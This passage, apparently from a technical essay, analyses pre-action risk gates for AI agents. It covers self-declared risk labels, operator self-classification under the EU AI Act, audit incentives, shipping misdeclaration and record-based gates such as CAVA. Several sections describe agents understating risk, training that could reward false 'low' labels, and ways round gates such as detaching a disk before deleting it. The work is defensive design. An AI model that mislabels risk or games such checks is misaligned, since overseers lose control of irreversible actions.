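| A8 | Transact within limits, such as blocking a card | Partially reversible |
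| A9 | Move funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 | Delegate or create other agents | Amplifying |

The operator lists the classes the agent may use and those it may not. An assessor can compare these lists with the agent's entitlements (the permissions its accounts hold) and with the log of its tool calls. For example, a coding agent may open a pull request, which proposes a code change, but may not merge it into the main code. If the agent's access token allowed merging, the claim that it may not merge would be false even if it had never done so. This check could have shown PocketOS that its domain-management token could also delete volumes.

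The classes still leave room for judgement. No class is specifically for deleting data, so an operator might register deleting a volume as an internal write, which counts as reversible, or as an infrastructure change, which doesn't. Hsu and colleagues expect borderline cases to take up committee time.

Different records would expose different kinds of understatement:

| How the operator understates risk | Records that would expose it |
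|---|---|
| Registers an action in a lower category | Account permissions, tool-call logs, and the affected system's undo and recovery terms |
| Leaves tools off the list | Account permissions, tool-call logs and the host's list of connected servers |
| Overstates human supervision | Approval logs with times, edits and rejections |
| Registers parts of one system separately | Records of shared credentials and delegated tasks, and a trace of one task across all the agents |
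| Leaves an old registration in place | The change history for the model, tools, permissions and controls |
| Gives a live system a test tag | Credentials, network connections and customer records |

Approval logs matter because an operator can believe that people are supervising an agent when the reviewers are only clicking "approve". In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent belongs in autonomy tier T2 if a person approves every material action. The logs have to show that reviewers consider what they approve, for instance that they take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject one. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in the more autonomous tier T3, even if the software requires approval for each action.

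Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but incorrect proposal to see whether they catch it. Nobody has yet established how fast an approval must be to count as a reflex, and the researchers call for field tests before institutions use such thresholds.

A system split across several registrations is harder to detect, because each registration can be accurate. One agent might retrieve customer data, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. If the operator registers them separately, the first two appear only to read data and draft payments. Hsu and colleagues would record the payment as an action of the whole system, and Liu and colleagues would give the system the highest tier of any agent in it. Either method works only if the assessor knows that the agents belong together. Narayanan and Nagaraj's software maps the connections between agents, but it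 reads them from configuration files written by the operator, so it would miss any connection the operator didn't declare.

Registrations can become outdated without any decision by the operator, such as when a model provider releases a new version or a connected server adds a tool. Hsu and colleagues therefore list changes that invalidate a profile, including new access, a more consequential class of action and the removal of an important control. Their two sample profiles expire after one month, or earlier if something material changes.

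A profile's level shows how much checking is behind it. At Level 1, the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings and runs no tests. Even this can reveal a conflict, such as a read-only policy for an agent whose credentials allow writing. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. A profile's overall level is the lowest level among its four parts, so testing the action list thoroughly doesn't raise the overall level if a claim about supervision is untested.

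Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and vendors have incentives to classify their agents favourably. They would treat any claim without evidence as unprofiled, a status that requires the institution to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. The draft contains no results from real deployments, so it doesn't show how often these comparisons would catch an understatement.

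### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

European law also lets some companies assess the risk of their own systems. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and normally treats systems for these uses as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), the provider (broadly, whoever develops a system and releases it under its own name) may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

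- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Article 6(4) requires a provider who uses the exemption to document the assessment before releasing the system and to give the documentation to national authorities on request. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

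The legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed deleting the registration duty, but that Parliament and the Council both restored it. A Council of the EU document describes the Commission's aim as reducing the burden on providers whose systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks. The final text keeps registration with simplified content, and providers must still document their assessment before release. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postpones the obligations for high-risk systems.

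An operator can become a provider by building an agent with someone else's product. In an example from CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a company's recruiting team uses Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists applicants. The company may be the provider of a high-risk system. Calling the ranking "preparatory" would probably not exempt the agent, since scoring applicants usually involves profiling them. An agent that only files applications by date has a much better claim to the exemption, but that claim would become outdated if the team later added a ranking step.

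The legal category is also a poor substitute for a risk label on an action. An agent that cleans up a shop's storage volumes could delete the production volume, but it would normally fall outside the high-risk category because Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI and doesn't rank software tools by the damage they can do.

### For and against letting operators classify themselves

The simplest argument for self-classification is that it costs less than outside assessment. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. Having an outside assessor examine every agent before its first use would cause long delays. Hsu and colleagues designed Level 1 profiles to be cheap enough for an institution to cover all its agents, and they reserve independent testing mainly for the riskier ones.

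The operator also knows more about how it uses an agent than the vendor or a regulator does. The same product may summarise public reports in one department and prepare payments in another. A single fixed tier for the product would be too strict for the first department or too lenient for the second. Article 6(3) addresses a similar problem, since a rule that treated every recruitment tool as high-risk would cover software that only sorts files.

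The operator saves money and time by choosing a low tier, which can also remove the tests that would expose a wrong label. If the capital reporter's operator falsely claims that a person approves every action, the agent drops from Tier 1 to Tier 3 and no longer needs prompt-injection tests. Its record may then contain no failures only because nobody ran those tests. Independently checking a sample of low-tier agents would reveal such cases, but the assessor first needs a list of those agents. For systems that use the EU exemption, the registration duty supplies that list, but the Commission proposed to delete this duty.

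## When a self-reported label can be trusted

Agents, tool authors and operators can all understate risk, but many institutions rely on self-reports from people who could gain by lying. Tax offices ask taxpayers to report their income, and shipping lines ask exporters what is in their containers. Whether a risk gate can rely on self-reports too depends on how well the argument against declared labels withstands objections.

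### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on declared labels has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The gate's decision depends on the label.
2. The party that the gate checks controls the label.
3. That party sometimes errs low, or gains from a low value.
4. Nothing corrects a false label before the action runs.
5. So the gate fails in the cases it exists for.

The five-line gate depends on the label, but other gates combine the label with further signals. Under a raise-only rule, for example, a label can make the gate stricter but never more lenient, so a false "low" gains the caller nothing. An operator can measure how much a gate depends on the label by replaying logged requests with only the label changed from "high" to "low" and counting how many verdicts change. If none do, the argument doesn't apply to that gate.

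The checked party can also have less control over the label than it seems. If the application fills in the field from the cloud provider's records, and the agent can't edit those records, the field holds a verified attribute. The remaining premises are harder to settle because they depend on what the label's writer wants and what happens after the action.

### Agents that share the operator's aims

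Most agents aren't trying to evade a gate, and an agent that wants what the operator wants has no reason to understate a risk. Economic theory partly supports this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act on the sender's message. The choice of message has no direct effect on the sender, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) point out, and the same is true of a risk field. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar.

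A small example shows how quickly the information can disappear. Suppose an action's risk *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The gate wants to apply scrutiny equal to *x*, while the agent wants slightly less, *x* − *b*, and both dislike large deviations more than small ones. The agent has two labels, "low" for risks below some cut-off *a* and "high" for the rest. The gate responds to each label with the average risk in its range, which is *a*/2 for "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 for "high". An agent whose action lies exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the labels, so its preferred scrutiny lies midway between the two responses:

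*a* − *b* = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ + 2*b*

If the agent shares the gate's preferences (*b* = 0), "low" covers the lower half of the scale. At *b* = 0.1 it covers everything up to 0.7. At *b* = 0.25 it covers the whole scale from 0 to 1, so the agent calls every action "low" and the label carries no information. *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, a tutorial on the model, calls this outcome a babbling equilibrium.

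In this example, the agent's bias is known and the gate adjusts for it. At *b* = 0.1, the gate treats "low" as an average risk of 0.35. The five-line gate treats "low" as safe, so it would do worse with the same agent.

People are often more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which senders' messages were more informative than predicted and receivers relied on them more than predicted. Developers might train a similar tendency into a language model, but experiments on people can't show whether they have succeeded.

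The theory also assumes that the sender knows the truth and chooses its own message. Shared aims therefore rule out deliberate understatement of risk, but a label can still be wrong because of an honest mistake or planted instructions.

### Audits after the action

An operator who can't correct a false label in time might still deter the caller from writing one. Suppose the operator checks some of the actions labelled "low" after they have run, and penalises the caller for each false label. Let *c* be the cost of a review to the caller, *q* the probability that the operator catches a false label, and *F* the penalty. Understating pays when

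*c* > *q* × *F*

If a review delays the caller by 10 minutes and the operator catches 2% of false labels, the penalty must exceed 500 minutes, or more than eight hours, for understating risk to lose the caller time on average. The operator can lower this threshold to 50 minutes by having reviewers answer within one minute or by catching 20% of false labels.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives a condition of the same form for people who report their own violations to an authority. A violator reports if the certain sanction for admitting the act is no greater than the sanction for concealing it multiplied by the probability of an examination. An authority that sets the two equal gets the same deterrence as it would without self-reporting and saves the cost of examining those who report.

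Audits sometimes miss a false label, which lowers the expected penalty. The probability of catching a false label, *q*, is therefore smaller than the share of labels the operator audits. An operator who audits 2.5% of "low" labels and recognises four out of five of the false ones audited has a *q* of 2%.

Under Kaplow and Shavell's optimal scheme, the authority most often examines people who report no harm, and never examines those who report the most harmful acts. The five-line gate does the opposite, reviewing actions labelled "high" and ignoring the rest. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, however, people report after the harm, when an examination can only expose a false report. A gate has to review "high" actions because the review can still prevent the damage. But if the operator wants more accurate labels, the additional checks should be of actions labelled "low".

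*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) explains why an unchecked report is so weak. In one interpretation of the model, a firm knows how much a project earned, but its investor can find out only through a costly audit. Townsend proves that the firm's payment must be the same for all outcomes that the investor doesn't audit. If it varied, the firm would always report the outcome with the smallest payment. For audited outcomes, the firm must pay less in total, including the cost of the audit, or it would never ask for one.

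A bond meets both requirements because the firm either pays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy, submits to an audit and pays less. In the five-line gate, by contrast, a caller that declares "high" is delayed and gets nothing in return. An operator could reduce this disadvantage by answering quickly, or by counting a correctly paused task as a success.

Townsend also shows that random audits can work better than fixed ones, because the threat of an audit keeps reports honest even when most reports are never audited. He assumes that audits are error-free and that both sides agree on the rules beforehand. An operator who reviews a random sample of actions labelled "low" can announce the rules, but can't guarantee that a reviewer will recognise every dangerous action.

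Audits are most useful when the action is reversible. An auditor who finds a wrongly edited file can restore it, so the false label does little harm even if the audit deterred nobody. Once the production volume has been deleted, the audit can only influence later labels. It will not influence a caller that doesn't know its label is false, like the firm in Kaplow and Shavell's example that fails to report a chemical because it doesn't know the substance is regulated and toxic.

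Damage to reputation can be a further penalty for mislabeling. A tool author who mislabels tools may lose users, if those users notice and can connect the tools to the author. An author who can publish again under a new name loses little. Operators could also pool their audits to work out how often each version of a model understates risk. That record would come mostly from ordinary sessions, so it would be a poor guide to sessions in which an attacker's text has influenced the agent. Operators would also have to start a new record for each version.

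### What a penalty means for a model

A fine can affect a tool author or an operator but not a model, which has no money. An operator who finds a false label can require approval for all of the agent's later actions. That protects the operator, but it doesn't change how the model writes labels unless someone retrains it.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes three possible deterrents to sending a false message: later checks with penalties, the effort of falsifying, and an aversion to lying. Falsifying a risk field takes no extra effort, since an agent can write "LOW" as easily as "HIGH". Developers would have to create the other two deterrents through training.

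Training could also lower the risk labels a model reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the outputs from well-rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose the reward depends on finishing a task within a time limit, and a HIGH label pauses the attempt until a simulated reviewer answers. Attempts with LOW labels will finish in time more often, so training will make LOW labels more likely, along with whatever else the model wrote in those attempts.

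The incentive condition applies here too, with reward in place of minutes. Suppose that risky tasks finish 90% of the time with a LOW label and 70% with a HIGH one. Choosing HIGH then lowers the expected reward by 0.2 of a finished task. If the developers catch 2% of false labels, they have to deduct the reward for more than ten finished tasks for each false label they catch. But developers who build the training tasks can often record the right label for every action in advance. If they catch every false label, deducting anything above 0.2 of a finished task is enough. They also need to penalise unnecessary HIGH labels, or the model may learn to mark everything HIGH.

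This is an argument about what a reward scheme would favour, and it doesn't establish that any existing model has learned to understate risk. The incentive to understate risk disappears if the label has no effect on the reward, or if the simulated reviewer answers at once without using up the time limit. To find out whether a particular model has learned to understate risk this way, researchers would need to know how its developers trained it, or compare its labels before and after training under such a scheme.

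### Labels that are right on average

An imperfect label can still be useful. Suppose 10,000 actions reach a gate and 40 of them are dangerous. The agent labels 1,000 actions "high", including 20 of the dangerous ones, and 9,000 "low", including the other 20. About 99.8% of the "low" labels are correct, and an action labeled "high" is nine times as likely to be dangerous as one labeled "low" (2% against 0.22%). A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the "high" actions. But a gate that allows every "low" action still lets half of the dangerous ones through.

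An agent that is good at recognising danger can produce this result. To illustrate again, suppose it considers 100 dangerous actions and recognises 80 of them. It abandons 60 of those and submits the other 20 labelled "high". It also submits the 20 it failed to recognise, labelled "low". The gate therefore receives 40 dangerous actions and misses half of them. An operator whose tests showed that the agent recognised 80% of dangers might have expected the gate to miss 20%.

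This is a selection effect, because the agent removes the cases it understands before the gate sees them. If the agent recognises a share *r* of dangerous actions and abandons a share *a* of those, the gate misses (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* × *a*) of the dangerous actions that reach it. With *r* at 80%, the results are:

| Recognised actions the agent abandons | Dangerous actions reaching the gate | Of these, labelled "low" | Share the gate misses |
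|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Half | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Three quarters | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The same 20 dangerous actions run in every row, so abandoning the others does no harm. The gate stops 80 dangerous actions if the agent never abandons the ones it recognises as dangerous, and none if it always abandons them. Safety training that teaches an agent to abandon more dangerous actions therefore leaves fewer for a gate based on the agent's own labels to stop.

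The calculation assumes that the agent labels honestly, that reviewers stop every dangerous action labelled "high", and that one judgement determines both whether the agent abandons an action and how it labels it. The effect disappears if the agent abandons nothing or recognises every dangerous action. It also disappears if the label comes from an independent judgement of the same quality, which would miss only 8 of the 40 actions, or a fifth. The verifier that Tang and colleagues ran on the agent's own model would probably fall between a shared judgement and an independent one, since two calls to one model are likely to miss some of the same actions. If the agent deliberately labels some of the recognised actions "low", the gate misses more than half.

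### Dangerous goods at sea

Container shipping also relies on self-reported labels. A shipper declares what a container holds, and the carrier uses the declaration to decide where to put the container on the ship. If the shipper misdescribes a flammable liquid, the carrier may put it beside a source of heat. IIMS, citing a 2023 review by the insurer Allianz, reports that some companies describe fireworks as toys or lithium-ion batteries as computer parts because shipping cargo as dangerous costs more.

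The most useful figures on false declarations come from *A comprehensive holistic approach to enhance safety* (2022), a white paper by the National Cargo Bureau, a US inspection body. The paper first appeared in July 2020, according to Maritime Professional's *NCB Calls for Container Stowage Reforms* (2020). The bureau inspected 500 containers and found that 55% failed, most often because the shipper had secured the cargo poorly. About 6.5% of the containers carrying dangerous goods held misdeclared goods. FreightWaves reports that each participating carrier chose containers by its own method, so the sample wasn't random.

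The same inspections offer some evidence that expected checks change behaviour. In these special inspections, 38% of the dangerous-goods containers leaving the United States failed, compared with 7.9% of the 32,387 containers in the bureau's routine inspections the year before the paper appeared. The special inspections included exporters that inspectors had never checked, and the bureau suggests that shippers comply more when they expect an inspection. That fits the incentive condition, but regularly inspected shippers may also have learned how to pack containers properly. The carriers' choice of containers could also explain part of the difference. Both percentages cover all defects, so they don't show how much expecting a check reduces false declarations.

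One carrier also fines shippers $4,000 to $35,000 for each misdeclared container (Maritime Reporter, 2019). If inspectors caught 2% of false declarations (an assumed rate), the expected fine would be $80 to $700 per container, and a shipper who saved more than that on freight would still gain by lying.

Stricter rules can make declarations less honest. Some carriers refuse calcium hypochlorite, a chemical that investigators have linked to several serious fires. According to the National Cargo Bureau, some shippers have declared it as bleaching powder or disinfectant to get it shipped. Under a ban, a shipper who declares the chemical honestly has the shipment refused instead of just paying a higher freight charge. Similarly, a gate that refuses every action labeled "high" gives callers a stronger reason to write "low" than one that only asks for approval.

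Shipping also shows that labels can be reliable on average and still leave a serious problem. In gCaptain's *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days*, Joe Kramek, head of the World Shipping Council, says the vast majority of shippers do the right thing. The article also cites Allianz's estimate that misdeclared cargo accounts for about a quarter of cargo-related incidents.

Government inspections cover many more containers, but their results count false declarations together with other faults. Seven countries reported 93,079 inspections for 2025 and found deficiencies in 10.36% of them, according to The Maritime Executive's *High Rate of Safety Deficiencies Found in Cargo Inspection Reports*. Annual rates compiled by the World Shipping Council for 2017 to 2024 range from 6.54% to 11.39%, with the highest in 2024. Years of inspections have evidently not eliminated the problem, although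 few countries report results and the rate also depends on which containers officials choose to inspect.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard, partners ramp up efforts targeting containers* (2025) reports a 60% deficiency rate in three warehouse checks that officials had targeted with customs screening data. This suggests that an operator could catch more false labels by auditing suspicious "low" actions first, though the rate doesn't show how common deficiencies are overall. The operator would still need some random audits to find the kinds of false label that nobody suspects.

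### What gives a declared label weight

A "high" label usually needs little supporting evidence. It triggers a review that delays the caller, so a caller has little to gain from using it falsely, and an unnecessary review does limited harm. The exceptions are an attacker who wants to overwhelm the reviewers with requests and an agent that marks everything "high" to avoid blame.

A "low" label deserves weight as evidence of safety only if several things are true together:

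- **The writer can know the answer.** An agent may know what it did ten minutes ago, but it can't learn from a volume's name which customers depend on the volume.
- **Nobody else could have dictated the label.** An agent that has read web pages, emails or shared notes may be repeating what an attacker wrote there.
- **Understating doesn't pay.** Either an honest "high" costs the writer nothing, or audits and penalties cost more than a review. The writer must also be able to respond to the penalty, which for a model means through training.
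- **The writer's record covers the right cases.** The error rate should come from dangerous actions that reached the gate, including ones it allowed, because a general test of recognition ignores the selection effect.

An operator can accept weaker support for a label if a mistake would be easy to repair. Accepting a "low" label for the "build" directory is reasonable if the agent created the directory during the session and has read nothing from outsiders, since an error would take a few minutes to fix. The same label on "vol-0417" would need much stronger support. To tell these cases apart, however, the gate needs evidence beyond the agent's own statement that the agent created the directory.

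## Computing risk from the action and from records the caller cannot edit

A gate that logs every call in a session can check whether the agent created the "build" directory. It can check many other claims against other records, such as the cloud provider's record of which machine uses a disk. With enough of these facts, the gate can derive the risk level without the caller's label. This takes more work than reading a field, and the operator has to trust whoever keeps the records instead of the caller.

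### From the call to a risk level

A gate that derives its own label takes these steps before each action:

1. Resolve the call to the exact operation and target. A name like "old-data" may point to a different disk tomorrow, so the gate replaces names with permanent identifiers.
2. Fetch facts about the target from the system of record, which is the system that others depend on for that fact. For a disk's connections, this is the cloud provider.
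3. Fetch the caller's authority, meaning what the agent's credentials allow and which resources the person who assigned the task may change.
4. Read the session's history, including what the agent has created, read, changed and spent.
5. Compute a level from these facts by fixed rules.
6. Treat a missing or outdated fact as high risk if the rules need it.
7. Bind the verdict to that exact call, so that the enforcement point runs nothing else.

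For deletions, the rules might look like this:

```
function deletion_level(call, session):
    target = resolve(call)
    facts = look_up(target, session)
    if a required fact is missing or too old:
        return HIGH
    if facts.in_use or facts.outside_task:
        return HIGH
    if facts.copy_elsewhere or facts.only_session_data:
        return LOW
    return HIGH
```

The value "only_session_data" is true if the agent created the target during this session and nobody else has written to it. The function never reads the caller's "risk" field. It returns LOW only when the records support that rating, while the five-line gate allowed everything that nobody had marked as dangerous.

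Suppose the agent now asks to delete "vol-0417", and that the tool's author and the operator have also mislabelled their parts. The gate might find these records:

| Declared field | Written by | Where the gate looks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk: low | Agent | The provider's list of attached disks, and the database's connection count | The server "shop-db-1" uses the disk and has 212 open connections |
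| irreversible: false | Agent | The provider's backup list and deletion terms | All seven backups are on "vol-0417", and API deletions have no undo period |
| environment: test | Operator | The provider's account records | "shop-db-1" belongs to the production account |
| readOnlyHint: true | Tool's author | The request that the tool sends to the provider | The request deletes a volume |

The last lookup depends on where the gate runs. A gate in the host receives only the tool's name and arguments, so it needs a table of tools that the operator's staff have reviewed. A gate between the tool and the cloud provider can read the request that the tool sends.

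The gate also finds that the agent's token can delete any volume in the company, while the user who assigned the cleanup manages only the "sandbox" project. This volume belongs to "storefront", and according to the session log, the agent did not create it. The volume is in use, lies outside the task and has no copy elsewhere, so the function returns HIGH and would do so even if one of the records were wrong.

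By contrast, the agent doesn't have to ask before deleting a scratch disk it created an hour ago. The gate allows the deletion because no machine uses the disk, it belongs to "sandbox", and only this session has written to it.

### When a lookup or the gate fails

Treating missing facts as high risk sends more actions to a person. If a deletion needs five lookups and each one independently succeeds 99% of the time, all five succeed about 95% of the time. About one deletion in twenty would then go to a person only because a record was unavailable. The gate can reduce these interruptions by requesting only the facts that an operation needs. Reading a log file, for example, doesn't require a list of backups.

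The gate itself can also fail. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate that requests review if its own code raises an error or its reviewer model doesn't respond. Thirteen automated tests check that it never silently allows an action in these cases.

Yang's results also suggest that a risk level is harder to get right than a verdict. AgentTrust, which mainly matches patterns in commands, chose the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios but the expected risk level in only 73.7%. So in at least 64 scenarios it reached the right verdict with the wrong level, which was possible because it determines the two partly separately. In a gate that compares the level with a threshold, the same errors could change the verdict. Yang wrote both the gate and the scenarios, so AgentTrust may score lower on actions from other sources.

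### Who may write a record

The lookups on "vol-0417" are useful because the agent can't edit the provider's list of attached disks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* includes advice on choosing such sources. It covers attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which a decision point compares facts about the requester, the target and the circumstances with a policy. A policy information point supplies these facts. In a risk gate, this would be the code that queries the cloud provider, the identity system and the session log.

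Under the guide's rules, a requester must not be able to change a target's attributes to influence the decision. Facts about the requester also need to come from an appropriate source. For example, only security staff should set a person's clearance, while the personnel department might maintain the person's name. For an agent, the team that issues credentials could maintain the record of its authority, and the agent should not be able to edit that record.

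Relying on cloud tags that the agent can edit breaks the first rule. The operator can remove the agent's permission to edit them, or have the gate check the provider's audit log and ignore any tag that an agent last changed.

Write protection isn't always enough, because an agent can change the fact that a record describes. Suppose an agent with permission to detach disks detaches "vol-0417" from the shop's server and then asks to delete it. The provider now correctly lists the disk as unattached, so a gate that reads only the current list would treat the disk as unused and could allow a deletion it would have blocked before the detachment. The session log contains the earlier detach call, so a gate that also reads the log can judge the deletion by the disk's state before the agent's first change.

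### How fresh a record is and who vouches for it

*Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019), a companion to the NIST guide, ranks attributes by how far an organisation should trust their origin. Self-reported values and values from a third party's public source get low confidence. Values from an authenticated source get medium confidence. Values get high confidence if they come from the original source, or from an authenticated source whose provider has also agreed to a service level.

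In one example, a record about a person named Joe Smith includes its origin, a confidence level of 1 for "self-reported", and the date of its last update, in 2015. Such a record might be enough for a request for public information but not for access to a sensitive system. A risk gate could attach the same kinds of details to "environment: test". A rule could then accept that value when the requested action is reading a file and reject it when the action is deleting a disk.

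The age of a record matters because inventories can be out of date. A company's list of disks may still assign "vol-0417" to a test project because someone compiled the list before the shop moved to that disk. The provider's attachment list is less likely to be out of date, since the provider has to track which machine uses a disk to serve data from it. A record that the system needs to run is usually a better source than one that people maintain only for reference.

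Hu and colleagues recommend storing recent attribute values so that decisions can continue when the original source is unreachable. This conflicts with treating missing facts as high risk, because the stored copy may be wrong. A gate can resolve the conflict by using old values only to block actions. If yesterday's copy shows "vol-0417" in use, the gate can stop the deletion, but if it shows the disk as unused, the gate still needs a current value before allowing the deletion.

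The gate also needs to verify that an answer came from the source. Hu and colleagues recommend encrypted connections and signed messages, with protection against replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine old message. To prevent this, the gate can include a fresh random number in its query and require the signed answer to contain the same number. An old message confirming that a backup exists would then fail the check.

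A signature doesn't make the signed statement true. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a lender may be certain which agency issued a credit score and still think the score is wrong.

The NIST guidance by Hu and colleagues also defines "environment" more narrowly than many agent settings do. It covers only conditions that the access-control system can detect when it decides, such as the time, location or threat level, and that nobody sets in advance. If an operator types "environment: test" into a settings file, that value doesn't meet the definition. The gate would itself have to detect the environment, for example from the account that owns the server.

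These lookups take time and money. NIST warns that one request for a document may require facts from several scattered sources, and that building and maintaining such a system may cost an organisation more than it is worth. It advises starting with well-defined, well-documented resources. For agents, an operator could begin with storage deletions, payments and permission changes, and skip the lookups for file reads.

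### One action in many notations

The procedure's first step is difficult because an agent can perform the same action in many ways. It might delete the volume through a terminal command, an MCP tool, a programming library or a button on a web page. A rule that matches only one exact command will miss the other methods. If a person approves that command, it is also unclear whether the approval covers the same deletion done another way.

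Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, proposes translating each event into a standard record, called a canonical action, before any rule reads it:

C(a) = (v, r, e, o, k, S, τ, u, m)

Here *a* is the original event. For the volume, the record might contain these values:

| Symbol | Field | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Version of the format | 1 |
| r | Type of runtime, meaning the software that carries out the action | MCP |
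| e | Program or tool | delete_volume |
| o | Operation, in a standard vocabulary | delete |
| k | Risk category | infrastructure change |
| S | Systems affected | cloud storage |
| τ | Reversible or not | false |
| u | Target | vol-0417 |
| m | Limited technical details from the component that captured the event | captured before execution |

CAVA then computes a fingerprint, F(a) = H(canon(C(a))). The function canon writes selected fields in a fixed format, and H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. Finding two different texts with the same code is practically impossible, so changing any selected field changes the fingerprint.

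The definition does not specify which fields the fingerprint includes. If the runtime type is one of them, the same deletion gets different fingerprints in a terminal and through MCP. An approval for a scratch disk also covers the production volume if the fingerprint leaves out the target.

CAVA also looks for general patterns in the canonical action and its context, such as data moving to a public address or a change that weakens a security control. The operator can then write one rule about public links instead of a rule for every file-sharing service. To apply that rule, CAVA needs information about who can see the destination and how sensitive the data is.

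In this design, an approval covers one action, identified by its fingerprint, and is valid only for a particular agent, session, policy version and period of time. If the agent gets approval to delete a scratch disk and then tries to delete "vol-0417" instead, the fingerprint doesn't match and the gate must request approval again. This prevents the agent from using a person's approval for an action that person never saw.

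A parser can read most of the fields from the call, but it can't tell from "vol-0417" whether a backup exists. Wang acknowledges that an action's severity depends on the account, the role, the data and the environment, and proposes connectors to other systems to supply this information. CAVA therefore mainly covers the first and last steps of the procedure, resolving the call and binding the decision, and the operator still has to provide the lookups in between.

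### What CAVA's benchmark measures

Wang tested CAVA on 384 variants, made by writing 96 scenarios in four notations: shell commands, MCP-style tools, browser actions and traces from hosted agents. The test also included two comparison systems, one that matched the exact text of a command and one that classified a command by its first words. The table shows the share of checks that each system passed.

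| Check | Number of checks | Exact text | First words | CAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten commands get the same fingerprint | 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Different actions get different fingerprints | 8 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| A dangerous command inside another command is still recognised | 14* | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless text that mentions a dangerous command is not flagged | 7* | 50% | 50% | 100% |
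| An approval covers only the approved action | 8* | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same action matches across runtimes | 16 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Risk patterns are recognised | 6 | 0% | 33% | 100% |

*Includes checks with parts of CAVA removed.

CAVA also passed the tests for detecting altered records of decisions. Although there were 384 variants, its perfect scores come from far fewer checks. Wang wrote both the scenarios and the system, so the 14 checks on nested commands were not a random sample of real nested commands. Even if they had been, passing all 14 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 19%.

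The comparison systems were also easy to beat. A rule that matches exact text by definition can't recognise a rewritten command, so its 0% on the first check gives no new information. Wang didn't compare CAVA with another gate that interprets commands.

Outside researchers can rerun the public benchmark but not the full product, because Wang's employer, which sells the commercial version, withholds the parsers it uses in production. For the cloud scenarios, the benchmark classified commands that would change resources but didn't run them, so it doesn't show whether CAVA's description of an effect matches what the cloud provider would do. Wang describes the results as regression evidence for a representative set of cases, meaning they can show whether a later version has broken something.

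This approach fails when a command's name doesn't show what it does, as with "npm test" or the script "release-prod.sh". Wang proposes marking such a script as poorly understood and requiring a dedicated parser, a trial run in isolation or a person's review. A parser may also interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it, so it is safer for the enforcement point to execute the structured operation that the gate examined than the agent's original text.

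### When the target changes after the check

A fingerprint can guarantee that the executed call is the same as the approved one, but the target may have changed since the gate checked it. Suppose the gate checks a disk at 14:02, finds it unused, and asks a person to approve its deletion. A colleague attaches the disk to a new server at 14:20, and the person approves the deletion at 14:40. The call still has the same target and operation, so the fingerprint matches, but the deletion now takes down the server.

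Hu and colleagues advise administrators not to update attributes while an authorization is in progress. That works if the decision takes milliseconds and one organisation controls the database, but an operator can't freeze a company's cloud resources for 38 minutes while someone reads a prompt.

The gate can instead repeat its lookups just before execution and ask again if an important fact has changed. A short gap remains between the second lookup and the deletion. Some services can close this gap by accepting a condition with the request, such as "delete this object only if it is still version 12". The service then checks the version and deletes the object in a single operation.

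CAVA's reversibility field could help here too. If the gate fills in that field from current records, includes it in the fingerprint and recomputes the fingerprint before execution, losing the only backup would invalidate the approval. Attaching the new server would not invalidate it unless the operator had added the disk's connections to the fingerprinted fields.

### A ledger of what the task has touched

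Some dangerous actions look harmless unless the gate knows what came before. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send email, but emailing an outsider after reading the database may leak customer data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore propose judging each action together with the path that led to it. They write a policy *j* as a function:

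π<sub>j</sub>(A, P<sub>i</sub>, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent and the information registered about it, P<sub>i</sub> is the list of steps it has completed, and s* is the action it proposes. Σ is a ledger shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce a decision.

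For each active task, the ledger records the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed, the information barriers that apply, and any work the agent has passed to other agents. An information barrier separates groups that must not share certain knowledge, such as a bank's advisers and its traders. The gate updates the ledger after each tool call.

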